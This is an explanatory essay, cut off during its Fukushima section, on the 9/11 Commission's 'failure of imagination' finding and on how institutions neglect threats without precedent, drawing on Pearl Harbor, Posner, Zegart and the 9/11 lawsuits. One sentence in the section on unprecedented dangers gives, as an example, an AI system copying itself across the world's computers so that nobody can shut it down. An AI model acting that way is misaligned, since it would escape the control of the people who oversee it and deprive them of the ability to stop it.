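# Failure of imagination and threats without precedent

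## What did the 9/11 Commission mean by a failure of imagination?

In the study of security and disasters, a failure of imagination is a failure to picture a possible danger, or to grasp its scale, well enough to prepare for it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 did much to popularise the phrase. Nineteen men from al Qaeda, the Islamist terrorist organisation that Usama Bin Ladin ran from Afghanistan, hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. In July 2004 the official American inquiry, the 9/11 Commission, wrote of the government's failings: "The most important failure was one of imagination." The Los Angeles Times' *9/11 Report Assails Failures* quotes the commission's chairman, the former New Jersey governor Thomas Kean, as saying that the country had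 suffered a failure of policy, management and capability "and, above all, a failure of imagination".

The Commission mostly meant that officials knew about al Qaeda and called it dangerous, but misjudged how big the danger was. The phrase alone suggests something broader, that nobody had thought of such an attack.

### The inquiry and its four findings

Congress and President George W. Bush created the Commission by law in November 2002, with five Republican and five Democratic members. In the 9/11 Commission's *Preface* (2004), the members reported that they had reviewed more than 2.5 million pages of documents and interviewed more than 1,200 people in ten countries, including nearly every senior official from the Bush and Clinton administrations with relevant duties. They had not set out to assign individual blame, and they reached their conclusions without dissent. Both facts help explain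 the wording, since "imagination" faults the government as a whole and members of both parties could agree on it.

The 9/11 Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The policy failure was that neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration made terrorism its overriding security concern. Officials in both regarded an invasion of Afghanistan, where the Taliban regime sheltered Bin Ladin, as practically inconceivable, and they delivered the same warning to the Taliban four times between 1998 and the summer of 2001. The Commission tied this directly to the failure of imagination, because a government that sees a threat as moderate will choose moderate measures. The government also still relied on capabilities from the late Cold War. The North American Aerospace Defense Command, which guards the continent's airspace, sometimes planned for hijacked aircraft,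 but only those arriving from overseas. The management failures were breakdowns in passing cases and information between agencies. In January 2000 the CIA tracked two future hijackers to Kuala Lumpur, lost them in Bangkok, and did not tell the FBI that one of them held an American visa.

### A question of proportion

The 9/11 Commission makes its full argument in chapter 11 of its report, *Foresight-and Hindsight*. Clinton, Bush and their top advisers told the Commission they had understood that Bin Ladin was a danger. The members accepted this up to a point, but the character and pace of the two presidents' policies made them doubt that either man had grasped how many people al Qaeda might kill, and how soon. They wrote that the threat "had not yet become compelling".

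The Commission inferred from how little leaders did that they had not fully believed in the danger. But leaders who did fully believe in it might have done just as little if they saw no workable option or feared the political consequences. The Commission recognized this, and wrote that history would judge leaders harshly if they had understood the gravity of the threat and had also known that their policies were unlikely to remove it soon. It chose the more charitable interpretation, and had some evidence for it.

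Most of that evidence concerns the size of the threat. Before September 2001, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, including 12 in the 1998 truck bombings of the embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and 17 sailors in the October 2000 attack on the destroyer USS Cole. The US effort to contain Serbia between 1995 and 1999, which the Commission called modest, was orders of magnitude larger than the effort against al Qaeda. The public was no more alarmed than the government. As far as the Commission could determine, no American polling organisation asked about terrorism in a major national survey in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001.

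Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House under both presidents, saw the problem more clearly than most. On 4 September 2001 he sent an angry note to Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, asking whether the government thought al Qaeda was "a big deal". One school of thought, Clarke wrote, treated the network as a nuisance that killed a score of Americans every 18 to 24 months. This is reasoning from a base rate, which means using the past frequency of a kind of event as a starting estimate for the future. Clarke's figure comes to between 10 and 13 deaths a year. At that rate al Qaeda would have needed more than two centuries to kill as many people as it killed on 11 September. Clarke conceded that current policy might well have been proportionate to that figure, which was a fair summary of the record but useless for predicting what al Qaeda was about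 to do.

Even Clarke underestimated the possible death toll. In the same note, he asked Rice to imagine the day after an attack that had killed "hundreds" of Americans. The Commission remarked that he did not write "thousands". *The Performance of the Intelligence Community*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement from April 2004, reports that former officials, one of them from Clarke's own team, also recalled a threat that could cause hundreds of casualties. Clarke was the official who pressed hardest for urgency, so indifference can't explain why his figure was low by a factor of about ten or less. His estimate is probably the best single piece of evidence for a failure of imagination.

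The government had a procedure for settling such questions, the National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgment that the intelligence agencies reach jointly and that Congress also notices. The estimate of July 1995 was good. Its authors predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and picked out the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation as points of vulnerability. They expected the attackers to be loose, transient groups. In 1996 and 1997 the agencies then learned that Bin Ladin headed an organised group with its own commanders and targets. The 1997 update left this out. It ran to six pages, mentioned Bin Ladin in three sentences and al Qaeda in none, and it was the last national estimate on terrorism that anyone completed before the attacks. (The Commission's executive summary dates the gap from 1995, passing over the update.)

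Officials disagreed about how much an estimate would have helped. John McLaughlin, then the deputy director of central intelligence, told the 9/11 Commission staff that such papers take a long time, that negotiation waters down their judgments, and that the main policymakers already understood the threat. Other officials valued the process because it brings disagreements to the surface. Nobody had forced senior officials to confront their large disagreement over whether they faced an especially venomous version of ordinary terrorism or something radically new. By 1998 an analyst at the Counterterrorist Center, the CIA-run unit responsible for the subject, had written a long, comprehensive study of Bin Ladin's organisation. Her supervisor judged it unpublishable and split the topic among four other analysts, but their shorter papers did not settle the question either. Two took more than two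 years to appear, and the other two were unfinished on 11 September.

### Four steps against surprise attack

Having found that officials misjudged the scale of the threat, the Commission asked whether a bureaucracy could have done better by routine. It thought so, because the intelligence agencies already had a routine. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American analysts spent decades working out how to forestall a surprise attack, chiefly a Soviet one. Versions differed, but the 9/11 Commission found four steps in almost all of them:

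1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify telltale indicators of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Where feasible, collect intelligence on those indicators.
4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least arrange to get an earlier warning.

The Commission then applied the steps to the use of aircraft as weapons. Officials in several agencies had already written down such scenarios, and the Commission looked for the work that should have followed.

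At the first step, the Counterterrorist Center never analysed how terrorists might use a hijacked or explosives-laden plane. It also never set up a red team, a group that thinks from the enemy's side. The Commission believed that a red team would soon have seen that the plotters' main difficulty was finding someone willing to die who could also fly a large jet, something terrorists had never managed before.

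If pilots are the bottleneck, the second step, listing the warning signs, is almost automatic. One sign would be a suspected terrorist who trains to fly large jets or tries to buy an advanced flight simulator. The Center drew up no such list, so at the third step nobody instructed the agencies to look for these signs.

The government still received two reports of the kind the missing list would have covered. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorist interest in aircraft training in Arizona. The second report concerned Zacarias Moussaoui. According to the 9/11 Commission (2004), he had about 50 hours of flying time and had never flown solo, yet he signed up for Boeing 747 simulator sessions at a school in Minnesota and paid the $6,800 balance in cash. The flight instructor thought it odd that a near-beginner wanted to fly large jets without seeking a pilot's licence, and reported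 it. Immigration officers arrested Moussaoui on 16 August. Later that month the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The briefing had no effect on the warnings the government issued, and the acting director of the FBI did not hear of the arrest until 11 September.

The instructor had no list of indicators, but caught the one anomaly that mattered through a sense of what student pilots normally want. Ramzi Binalshibh, who had relayed money to Moussaoui, later claimed that the plot's leaders might have called off the operation had they known of the arrest. His claim is limited evidence because it is a plotter's testimony given after the event, but it suggests that the third step could have helped even if analysts had never worked out the whole plan.

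At the fourth step, neither the intelligence agencies nor aviation security experts examined how an airliner's layers of defence would hold up against hijackers who meant to die. The Commission thought any serious look could have led to hardened cockpit doors, longer no-fly lists, air marshals on domestic flights, and searches of passengers the airlines' screening system had already flagged. Aircrews had learned to avoid confrontation with hijackers, which makes sense when hijackers want to bargain.

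The Commission concluded that the methods "were not really tried". Analysts had mostly not applied them to al Qaeda, so the record does not show that analysis is unable to anticipate this kind of surprise. The one important exception was al Qaeda's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Analysts were therefore able to apply the methods to this enemy, but they did so for weapons that everyone already considered catastrophic. Staffing was part of the reason for the neglect. The Center had 30 to 40 analysts, most of them busy supporting the collection of intelligence. It set up a branch for strategic assessment in July 2001, and the branch's new chief started work on 10 September.

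The methods might not have worked even if analysts had tried them. When the Commission chose aircraft as its test case in 2004, it already knew that the attackers had used them. An analyst in 1999 would have had to apply the same four steps to truck bombs, boats, poisons and much else, each with its own indicators to watch. Clarke testified that there were tens of thousands of threat warnings, and probably hundreds of thousands. Flight training for large jets looks like an unusually good indicator, since few suspects can have sought it, but we can only guess whether the Center would have picked it out from all the others in time.

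### Pearl Harbor and the unfamiliar

The Commission opened its chapter with this difficulty, quoting Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the American military. Her book on Pearl Harbor won the Bancroft Prize for history in 1963. According to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), Donald Rumsfeld, defense secretary when al Qaeda struck, reportedly made the book required reading for his staff.

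In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) tried to explain how a country with so many warnings could have been so unready. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington usually predicted Japan's moves correctly. Her explanation relied on distinguishing signals, the evidence that points to what the enemy will actually do, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or contradictory evidence around them. As Zarate and Sokolski (2009) recount her argument in *Nuclear Heuristics*, analysts in 1941 had relevant material, but they also had too much irrelevant material, and a good deal of it supported the wrong interpretations.

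On 27 November 1941, ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Navy Department sent its commanders a war warning that told them to expect an aggressive Japanese move within days. The dispatch, which *Pearl Harbor Warnings* reproduces, lists the likely targets as the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo. The Navy was right to expect war and nearly right about the timing, but it did not list Hawaii as a target.

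Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won a Nobel Prize, wrote the foreword to the book, and SKMurphy (2018) reprints long extracts from it. Schelling denied that the government had been napping. He thought it was as expectant as any government had ever been, but "just expected wrong." He blamed strategic analysis more than warning, because planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A contingency they have not considered seriously looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and see no need to consider it seriously.

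This reasoning is circular. Planners decline to consider a contingency because it looks strange, but it looks strange only because they have not considered it. They never consult evidence about how likely it is. More intelligence may therefore not help, because the people who receive a report about the neglected contingency already find it odd and set it aside.

Schelling warned of "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". One can see something of this even in Clarke. The 9/11 Commission found that in March 2001 he warned Rice that terrorists might set off a truck bomb beside the White House, calling it their "weapon of choice". Truck bombs had killed 224 people at the two African embassies, and a planner who stopped guarding against them would have been negligent. Familiar dangers are often familiar because they are common. Schelling's argument shows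 that it is a mistake to infer "this will not happen" from "we have not thought about this". But it gives no way of telling which strange contingencies deserve attention, and most of them probably are as improbable as they look.

Schelling and Wohlstetter also emphasized different problems. In Wohlstetter's account, the signals would have been hard for anyone to hear, while Schelling thought the greater danger lay in what the listeners expected. The Commission's diagnosis is closer to Schelling's, since it faults officials for a poor sense of what al Qaeda could do. Its four-step method is in effect a way to break the chain at the first link, by making someone routinely consider the strange contingency.

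The Commission took its caution about hindsight from Wohlstetter, who observed that a signal is always crystal clear after the event, because everyone can then see what disaster it was signalling. Psychologists call the general tendency to see past events as more foreseeable than they were "hindsight bias". Moussaoui's simulator lessons, for example, look like a decisive clue today, but in August 2001 his was one odd immigration case in a summer full of alarms, most of which pointed to attacks overseas.

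### Without precedent, and where a warning can fail

"Unfamiliar" and "radically new" each cover several distinct ideas. A threat without precedent is a danger with no past instance of the same kind and scale, and it can lack a precedent in three senses.

Some dangers have never occurred anywhere. One example is a catastrophic AI scenario, a described sequence of events in which advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. In one such scenario, an AI system copies itself across the world's computers and nobody is ever able to shut it down. Other dangers have occurred, but only on a smaller scale. Al Qaeda had bombed American targets before 2001, but its deadliest attack had killed hundreds of people rather than thousands. Others are new only to the institution that has to deal with them. Specialists at the Office of Naval Intelligence knew about boat bombs, but the 9/11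 Commission staff found no sign that the intelligence agencies had analysed the danger before one nearly sank the Cole.

These call for different remedies. When a threat is new only to the institution, it can consult people who know of earlier cases. When only the scale is new, analysts can extrapolate from smaller cases, at some risk. When nothing of the kind has ever happened, they have to reason from how the threat would work, as a red team would have done with the hijackers' need for a pilot. The attacks of 2001 were new in two of these senses, since terrorists had never before used a large airliner as a weapon and had never killed so many Americans.

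A warning can also fail in three ways. Nobody may describe the danger, as when the Counterterrorist Center did not examine the use of aircraft as weapons. People may hear of the danger but think it unlikely or small, as did the officials who took al Qaeda for a nuisance. Or they may believe the warning but fail to respond adequately. In December 1998 Tenet wrote to senior intelligence officials, "We are at war." The head of the National Security Agency thought the memorandum applied only to the CIA, CIA officials thought it was for everyone else, and it changed little. The wish for certainty can also stall action. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) argues from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War that military planners who count on an unmistakable warning may never get one.

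The Commission used "imagination" to mean both picturing a threat and believing in it, and most of its evidence concerns believing. Its most telling comparison is between the alarms of December 1999 and the summer of 2001. In December 1999 Jordanian police arrested 16 al Qaeda terrorists who were planning bombings, and an American customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border for an attack on Los Angeles airport. The story led the television news for a week. The FBI, which at other times shared almost nothing, passed information on freely, and local police and airport managers saw intelligence they had never seen before. It helped that people were already nervous about computer failures at the turn of the millennium, but the Commission gave at least as much weight to everyone knowing that an actual man was under arrest: "Terrorism had a face." In the summer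 of 2001 Tenet and Clarke's group sounded the alarm as loudly as they could, on intelligence that al Qaeda was planning something very big. This time they had no arrested suspect to point to, almost all of the intelligence was secret, and the country did not react.

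## Was imagination what failed before 9/11?

Records from the 1990s contain several signs that people in government had imagined such an attack. The 9/11 Commission itself wrote of suicide hijacking that "the possibility was imaginable, and imagined". In most of the cases it collected, someone described the danger reasonably well, but the idea later got lost because colleagues thought it unlikely or had no way to deal with it.

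### Scenarios already on paper

One of the earliest warnings came from Abdul Hakim Murad, an accomplice of Ramzi Yousef, who organised the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and later worked in Manila on a plan to blow up a dozen American airliners over Asia. In early 1995 Murad told the Philippine authorities that he and Yousef had also talked about flying a plane into CIA headquarters, and the authorities passed this on to the CIA. In *Spying Blind*, a study of the CIA and FBI before the attacks, Zegart (2007) remarks that this looks like a smoking gun in hindsight, but that it is much harder to prove officials should have seen it that way at the time. Murad had already described the idea to them, so they probably failed to believe it rather than to imagine it. In 1996 President Clinton set up a commission on aviation security under Vice President Al Gore, which consulted experts inside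 and outside government. Its report concentrated on bombs placed aboard aircraft, the main method in the Manila plan, and did not mention suicide hijackings.

Clarke, at the White House, took the danger seriously. In 1998 he ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet on the ground in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. He asked officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Secret Service what they could do. The Pentagon said it could scramble fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia but would have to ask the President for rules of engagement, and there was no mechanism for doing so. The exercise ended without a clear solution. In this case officials failed to act on a threat they had considered, even though they had learned from the exercise what was missing.

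The FAA's intelligence office went furthest in naming the threat. In August 1999 its analysts summarised what they knew about a possible Bin Ladin hijacking and included a "suicide hijacking operation" among the main scenarios. They judged it unlikely, "an option of last resort", because dead hijackers could not negotiate and they assumed that al Qaeda wanted to trade hostages for Omar Abdel Rahman, the imprisoned "Blind Sheikh". The analysts had imagined the threat but failed to believe in it, though they had a reason. In December 1998 the President's daily intelligence briefing had reported that Bin Ladin was involved in planning a hijacking for just that purpose. But they also had evidence against their assumption, since al Qaeda's suicide bombers had driven trucks into two American embassies in August 1998 without making any demands. The CIA might have been able to explain what sort of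 dialogue al Qaeda wanted, but it wrote no assessment of hijacking scenarios.

The closest match came from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), where someone planning an exercise proposed a scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashes into the Pentagon. The planners dropped the idea early on because it distracted from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea, and because they found it too unrealistic. Dismissing the scenario as unrealistic was a failure to believe it could happen. The worry about distraction had more to do with priorities, and a planner could have raised it while taking the scenario seriously.

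No one had ever carried out a successful attack using a hijacked airliner as the weapon, but one group may have tried. The Algerians who hijacked an airliner in 1994 most likely meant to blow it up over Paris, or possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1998 the intelligence agencies also received uncorroborated reports that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, and that someone might fly an aircraft loaded with explosives into an American city.

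These scenarios weaken the popular version of the diagnosis, in which nobody thought of using aircraft as weapons, more than they weaken the Commission's. Its members held that finding one expert who can imagine such an attack is not enough, and that agencies also have to test the scenario and act on it. Clarke told them that he owed his awareness more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings. If the official most worried about aircraft was getting his scenarios from novels, the government had imaginative people but no reliable way to use their ideas.

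### Could anyone have picked out the right warning?

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and legal scholar, doubted that any such routine could do what the Commission hoped. He published "The 9/11 Report: A Dissent" in the New York Times in August 2004 and expanded it into books. Renke (2008) reviews the whole argument in *U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy*. In Posner's view, intelligence agencies face limits that no reorganisation can remove. The enemy chooses the time, place and means of attack, and can change them if he suspects discovery. Information is scattered among agencies that have both good and bad reasons for keeping secrets. Any large body of evidence can be read in many ways, and the correct reading looks obvious only after the event.

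Posner also argued that new kinds of attack are especially hard to foresee because analysts need a hypothesis to sort their evidence, and they readily adopt one about something that has happened before. It is much harder to organise their work around an event that has never happened, such as the use of airliners as missiles. Incentives add to the difficulty by discouraging dissent, since a lone dissenter who is wrong takes all the blame, while analysts who share a mistaken consensus split it. Someone who is right about the general danger will still be wrong about particular dates and targets, and each false alarm makes colleagues less inclined to listen.

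Much of this is compatible with the Commission's account. Both sides thought that people struggle to take an unfamiliar threat seriously, and they disagreed mainly about whether government can do much about it. In *Danger in 'Fixing' CIA*, Posner (2005) wrote that the causes of intelligence failure "are inherent in the nature of intelligence", so nobody can repair the system the way they would repair a broken watch. He thought pretending otherwise was dangerous, because a public that trusts in perfect warning will spend too little on border controls, visitor screening and vaccine stocks.

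The Commission anticipated the charge of hindsight and began its analysis by asking whether insights that seem apparent now would have meant anything to people at the time. It answered the claim that warning has inherent limits by noting that analysts had mostly not tried their four-step method on al Qaeda. That is a fair reply to anyone who cites 9/11 as proof that warning has reached its limits, even if the method might have failed too. Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, reports Posner's view that the limits on prevention were "probably already reached". This view is hard to reconcile with the neglect the Commission documented, and with Posner's own main proposal, a domestic intelligence service separate from the FBI. Renke reports that Posner wanted such a service partly because he thought good intelligence work takes a vivid imagination, which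 he did not think police officers normally had.

The best evidence for Posner's side comes from Clarke, who had good reason to say that he had warned everyone. He testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been just one more speculative theory among the tens or hundreds of thousands of threat warnings he recalled. The Commission names only a handful of reports about aircraft as weapons. Even if there were 20, that would be at most one warning in 1,000, and perhaps one in 10,000. An analyst who treated all the aircraft reports as urgent would have had to treat a great many other reports the same way.

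This is a strong argument against expecting anyone to have found the plot in the files, but a weaker defence of the government's preparations, because the government could protect aircraft without choosing among 100,000 warnings. Many warnings repeat each other or concern the same few methods, and the FAA's analysts had reduced the hijacking threat to a short list. They would have done better to ask how much it would cost to prepare for a suicide hijacking as well. Telling aircrews that some hijackers might want to die would have cost little. Moving fighters to guard against such an attack would have been expensive, and the Commission admitted that this "would have been a tough sell" before anything had happened.

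### Agencies that knew and could not change

The political scientist Amy Zegart blamed the agencies' inability to adapt to the end of the Cold War. She rejected both failure of imagination as an explanation and Posner's fatalism, and wrote that the agencies' problems were not "failures of foresight." She defined adaptation as change large enough to keep pace with changes in the outside world, so a long list of new initiatives does not qualify if the threat grows faster.

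She argues that officials recognised the gravity of the threat, understood that the agencies had to change to meet it, and achieved very little of that change. To support the first claim, she points out that the director of central intelligence named terrorism as a significant danger in his public threat assessment every year from 1994, and ranked it first in February 2001. For the other two, she looked at twelve unclassified studies from between 1991 and 2001, which made 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies. The government fully implemented 35 and took no action on 268.

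In *9/11*, a post answering readers about hindsight bias, Zegart (2007) reported that 84% of the recommendations dealt with just four problems: information sharing, the agencies' inability to work as a team, weak priority-setting and poor human intelligence. The official inquiries found the same weaknesses after the attacks. The recommendations all predate September 2001, so using them as evidence protects against hindsight bias much better than rereading old threat reports does, though not completely. Government commissions everywhere produce recommendations that go unused, and without a comparison to agencies that avoided disaster, we can't tell how unusual 268 unused recommendations are.

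Zegart attributes the paralysis to organisations' resistance to internal reform, the self-interest of politicians and officials, and a fragmented federal government in which legislation is easy to block. The case of Khalid al-Mihdhar, the future hijacker whose American visa the CIA did not mention to the FBI, illustrates the first of these causes. The CIA learned his full name in January 2000 but did not put him on the State Department's watch list until 23 August 2001. The agency had no formal training in watchlisting and had never made a habit of it. One CIA employee told congressional investigators that he thought watchlisting was "not incumbent" even on the agency's special Bin Ladin unit. Adding a known al Qaeda operative to a list did not require more imagination, although the Commission doubted that watchlisting alone would have stopped the attacks.

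The Commission would probably reply that it had already said much of this. It treated capabilities and management as separate failures, and called the missed opportunities symptoms of the government's "broader inability to adapt how it manages problems". But it would dispute Zegart's first claim. Annual testimony and lines in presidential speeches show that leaders called terrorism dangerous, which the Commission never denied. It doubted that they had grasped the scale of the danger, and it thought "it is hardest to mount a major effort while a problem still seems minor." On this view, the reforms stalled because too few people believed they were urgent.

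Both sides explain the same slow response, one by weak belief in the threat and the other by weak organisation. Events after the attacks help to test these explanations, because by then officials believed in the threat. Policy changed almost at once, and the United States invaded Afghanistan within weeks, after years in which officials had thought an invasion practically inconceivable. The FBI changed more slowly, although its director, Robert Mueller, had money, political support and a clear sense of urgency, and made information technology one of his top priorities. In February 2005 he had to tell Congress that the bureau's new electronic case-file system had cost $170 million and did not work. The Commission's explanation therefore fits the failure to go after al Qaeda in Afghanistan, and Zegart's fits the failure to find its men in the United States.

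She also gives a less flattering account of the millennium alert of December 1999. Diana Dean, the customs inspector who caught Ahmed Ressam with explosives, stopped him because he was fidgety. Her agency was not on heightened alert, and she recalled nobody telling her to watch for terrorists. The Commission agreed that the alarm in Washington had played no part in his detention. Dean's experience and luck led to the arrest, which did much to make the threat seem real.

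### Reforms that address another failure

Long and Rovner (2005), in *Theories of Failure and Intelligence Reform*, argued that the Commission's theory of why intelligence failed was underdeveloped and that its reforms did not follow from it. They also published a companion article, *The Perils of Shallow Theory*. In a 2006 exchange with Zegart, *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?*, they disputed her rival theory that intelligence agencies had failed to adapt. Some evidence in Zegart's book supports their position, since direct spending on counterterrorism roughly quintupled during the 1990s while other intelligence budgets were tight.

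The Commission's best-known proposal, a national intelligence director to oversee the agencies and their common programme, gives some reason to doubt that its remedies followed from its diagnosis. Its reasoning, which Renke quotes at length, was that in each missed opportunity nobody was firmly in charge of the case. The members kept asking witnesses, "Who is the quarterback?" This argument is coherent, but it concerns a failure of management and has little to do with imagination, which the Commission had called the most important failure. The remedy that does address imagination is the method the Commission described for making analysts routinely consider strange attacks. A new director could order analysts to use that method, but he might equally impose one view on everyone. Posner feared this, and wanted several agencies to study the same evidence so that the whole government would not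 share one group's blind spot.

Richard Falkenrath, a former deputy homeland security adviser in the Bush White House, made a similar complaint in a winter 2004–05 review essay. He praised the Commission's history but found that its discussion of the four failures never explained how different policies could have prevented the attacks. That gap matters for the claim about imagination, because ranking one failure above the others requires some idea of what would have happened without it.

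### Foreseeable in law

Lawsuits for damages required the courts to decide whether anyone could have foreseen the attacks. About seventy people who had been injured or represented the dead, along with ten owners of damaged property, sued the airlines, the airport security companies, Boeing and the operators of the World Trade Center, among others. The defendants asked Judge Alvin Hellerstein to dismiss the claims. The airlines argued that terrorists had never before used a hijacked airliner to destroy buildings, and the Trade Center's operators said they had no duty to guard against "crimes unprecedented in human history".

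In *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), Judge Hellerstein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss the claims. He accepted that terrorists might never before have deliberately flown planes into buildings, but reasoned that an airline could reasonably foresee that a hijacked plane might crash and kill people on the ground. The crashes therefore fell within the "class of foreseeable hazards" that passenger screening exists to prevent. He applied the same reasoning to Boeing's cockpit doors. Terrorists had often hijacked planes and had often blown themselves up, and although nobody had yet combined the two, he could not say that a manufacturer could not have foreseen the risk of a crash.

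This test is much easier to meet than prediction. Under New York law, the harm must be of the general kind that a precaution is there to prevent, but the precise way it happens can come as a surprise. Hellerstein contrasted the airlines' case with an earlier one in which a petrol station let a customer leave his engine running and the car rolled into someone. The station was not liable, because the rule about engines exists to prevent fires and explosions. For the airlines, the question was what might happen if hijackers got into the cockpit. Nobody had to say how likely a hijacking was, who would attempt it or when, or that the hijackers would aim for the Twin Towers. An intelligence analyst has to answer at least some of those questions before a warning is of much use.

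The ruling was also provisional. No one had yet gathered evidence, and Hellerstein had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true. He did not find any defendant negligent. He also weighed policy questions, such as who could best prevent the harm. Sebok (2003), in *Judge Hellerstein's Ruling on the September 11 Suits*, thought Hellerstein had weighed them badly. New York's highest court had sometimes refused to recognise a duty because it would expose a company to too many claims, as when it ruled that the electricity company Consolidated Edison owed no duty to a man who fell on dark stairs in the 1977 blackout. A judge may therefore decide whether a duty exists for reasons that have little to do with what anyone could have expected.

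Later rulings show how much foreseeability depends on how the event is described. *In re September 11 Litigation* (Hellerstein, 2009) dismissed a claim that American Airlines was liable for the second tower, which a United plane had hit. The tower's owner argued that if American had reported its own hijacking promptly, fighters might have intercepted the other aircraft. Hellerstein rejected this mainly because the FAA had found out for itself within minutes, but he also held that American could not have foreseen a second hijacking that morning. Sebok (2009), in *The District Court Decision in the Remaining 9/11 Litigation*, agreed with the result but found it ironic, because the airlines had made much the same argument in 2003 and lost. JURIST's *Federal judge grants summary judgment against 9/11 negligence claim* (2012) reports that Hellerstein also rejected a claim that United was liable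 for 7 World Trade Center because hijackers had passed a checkpoint in Portland before boarding another airline's flight in Boston. He held that this chain of events lay outside United's "range of apprehension".

People who argue about whether 9/11 was predictable often have different descriptions of it in mind. It is foreseeable that a hijacked plane could kill people on the ground, but not that a particular neighbouring building would collapse. Posner was mostly right that the specific plot was hard to predict, but the Commission's complaint about the lack of precautions requires only that the general hazard was foreseeable.

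### What remains of the diagnosis

Thinking about the general hazard would still not have been enough. The FAA's policy was for crews to cooperate fully with hijackers, so a stronger cockpit door might have stayed shut only until someone threatened a passenger. To change that policy, officials had to believe that some hijackers wanted to die. The FAA's analysts had written down that possibility but dismissed it because they assumed hijackers would want to bargain, an assumption al Qaeda's truck bombs had already put in doubt. The Commission's case is strongest here, because officials failed to believe what al Qaeda wanted as well as how many people it could kill.

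The claim that this was the "most important" failure is much weaker. The Commission never showed that a government with a better sense of the threat, but with the same agencies, would have stopped the attacks. Clarke believed in the danger more than almost anyone, and he admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented 9/11 even if the government had accepted and acted on it immediately. A president who fully shared his alarm in January 2001 would have inherited a Counterterrorist Center with very few analysts working on Bin Ladin (five by the day of the attacks, according to Zegart) and an FBI whose computers could not search its case files for the words "flight training school".

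## Have societies ever acted on a danger that had never occurred?

The arguments over 9/11 all start from a disaster, and disasters are a poor sample for judging whether people neglect a danger because it has no precedent. Jensen's *An Analysis of Failure* compared the official findings on Pearl Harbor, the 2001 attacks and Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, and found a lack of imagination in every case, along with poor planning and a reluctance to share information. But, like Zegart's count of unused reforms, it includes no comparison with agencies that avoided disaster, so these faults may explain very little.

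A fairer test would include cases in which people acted before anything had gone wrong, and would check whether the neglected dangers were new. Two of the best-documented recent failures, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Britain's planning for Covid-19, involved dangers that had precedents.

### Fukushima and Covid-19

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water knocked out the emergency generators, batteries and switchgear, and three reactor cores were severely damaged. The Jogan tsunami had struck the same coast in 869 and, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), flooded a comparable area of the plain north of the plant. The danger therefore had a precedent, but one outside institutional memory.

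The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had raised its estimate of the largest likely wave more than once. For the original permits, its engineers used the 1960 Chilean tsunami as the worst case and estimated a height of 3.1 metres at the site. In 2002 a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers gave 5.7 metres, and TEPCO raised some of its seawater pumps. In 2008 its analysts modelled the Jogan tsunami, which gave waves of about 9 metres. They also modelled a magnitude 8.2 earthquake close to Fukushima, which a government research body considered possible. This gave waves of up to 10.2 metres, with water reaching 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. In 2011 the water reached 15.5 metres. The close match was partly luck, since the actual earthquake was much larger than the one they had modelled.

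TEPCO did not act on these figures. It asked the engineers' society for a further review, which would take about three years. Meanwhile, it went back to the 2002 method, which gave 6.1 metres with updated data. Its staff later told the National Research Council committee that there was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, that neither the society nor the government expected one there, and that nobody had settled where the Jogan tsunami began. TEPCO (2011) also reported that its survey had found no Jogan sediment in the south of the prefecture. The company explained its studies to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, at a meeting that one official remembered as lasting 30 or 40 minutes.

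These reasons depend on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases from which a base rate is taken. Japan's official forecasters divided the north-eastern coast into zones and estimated each zone's earthquakes from its own history, which gave a magnitude of about 7.7. If they had counted everywhere in the world that one plate slides beneath another, they would have found four earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more in the previous century. The local record was also short compared with the time between very large tsunamis. Researchers had estimated in 2001 that these might hit the coast every 800 to 1,100 years, and by 2011 it had been 1,142 years since the Jogan tsunami. Such intervals are rough, but they gave no reason to assume that the next one was far off.

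The parliamentary inquiry, NAIIC, called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people should have foreseen. Hindsight bias doesn't fully explain that verdict, because a government geologist had pressed regulators about the Jogan tsunami at a public hearing in June 2009. Protection was also feasible. The Onagawa plant was much closer to the epicentre and was hit by a 13-metre tsunami, but its main site was 14.8 metres above sea level, and all three reactors were in cold shutdown within half a day.

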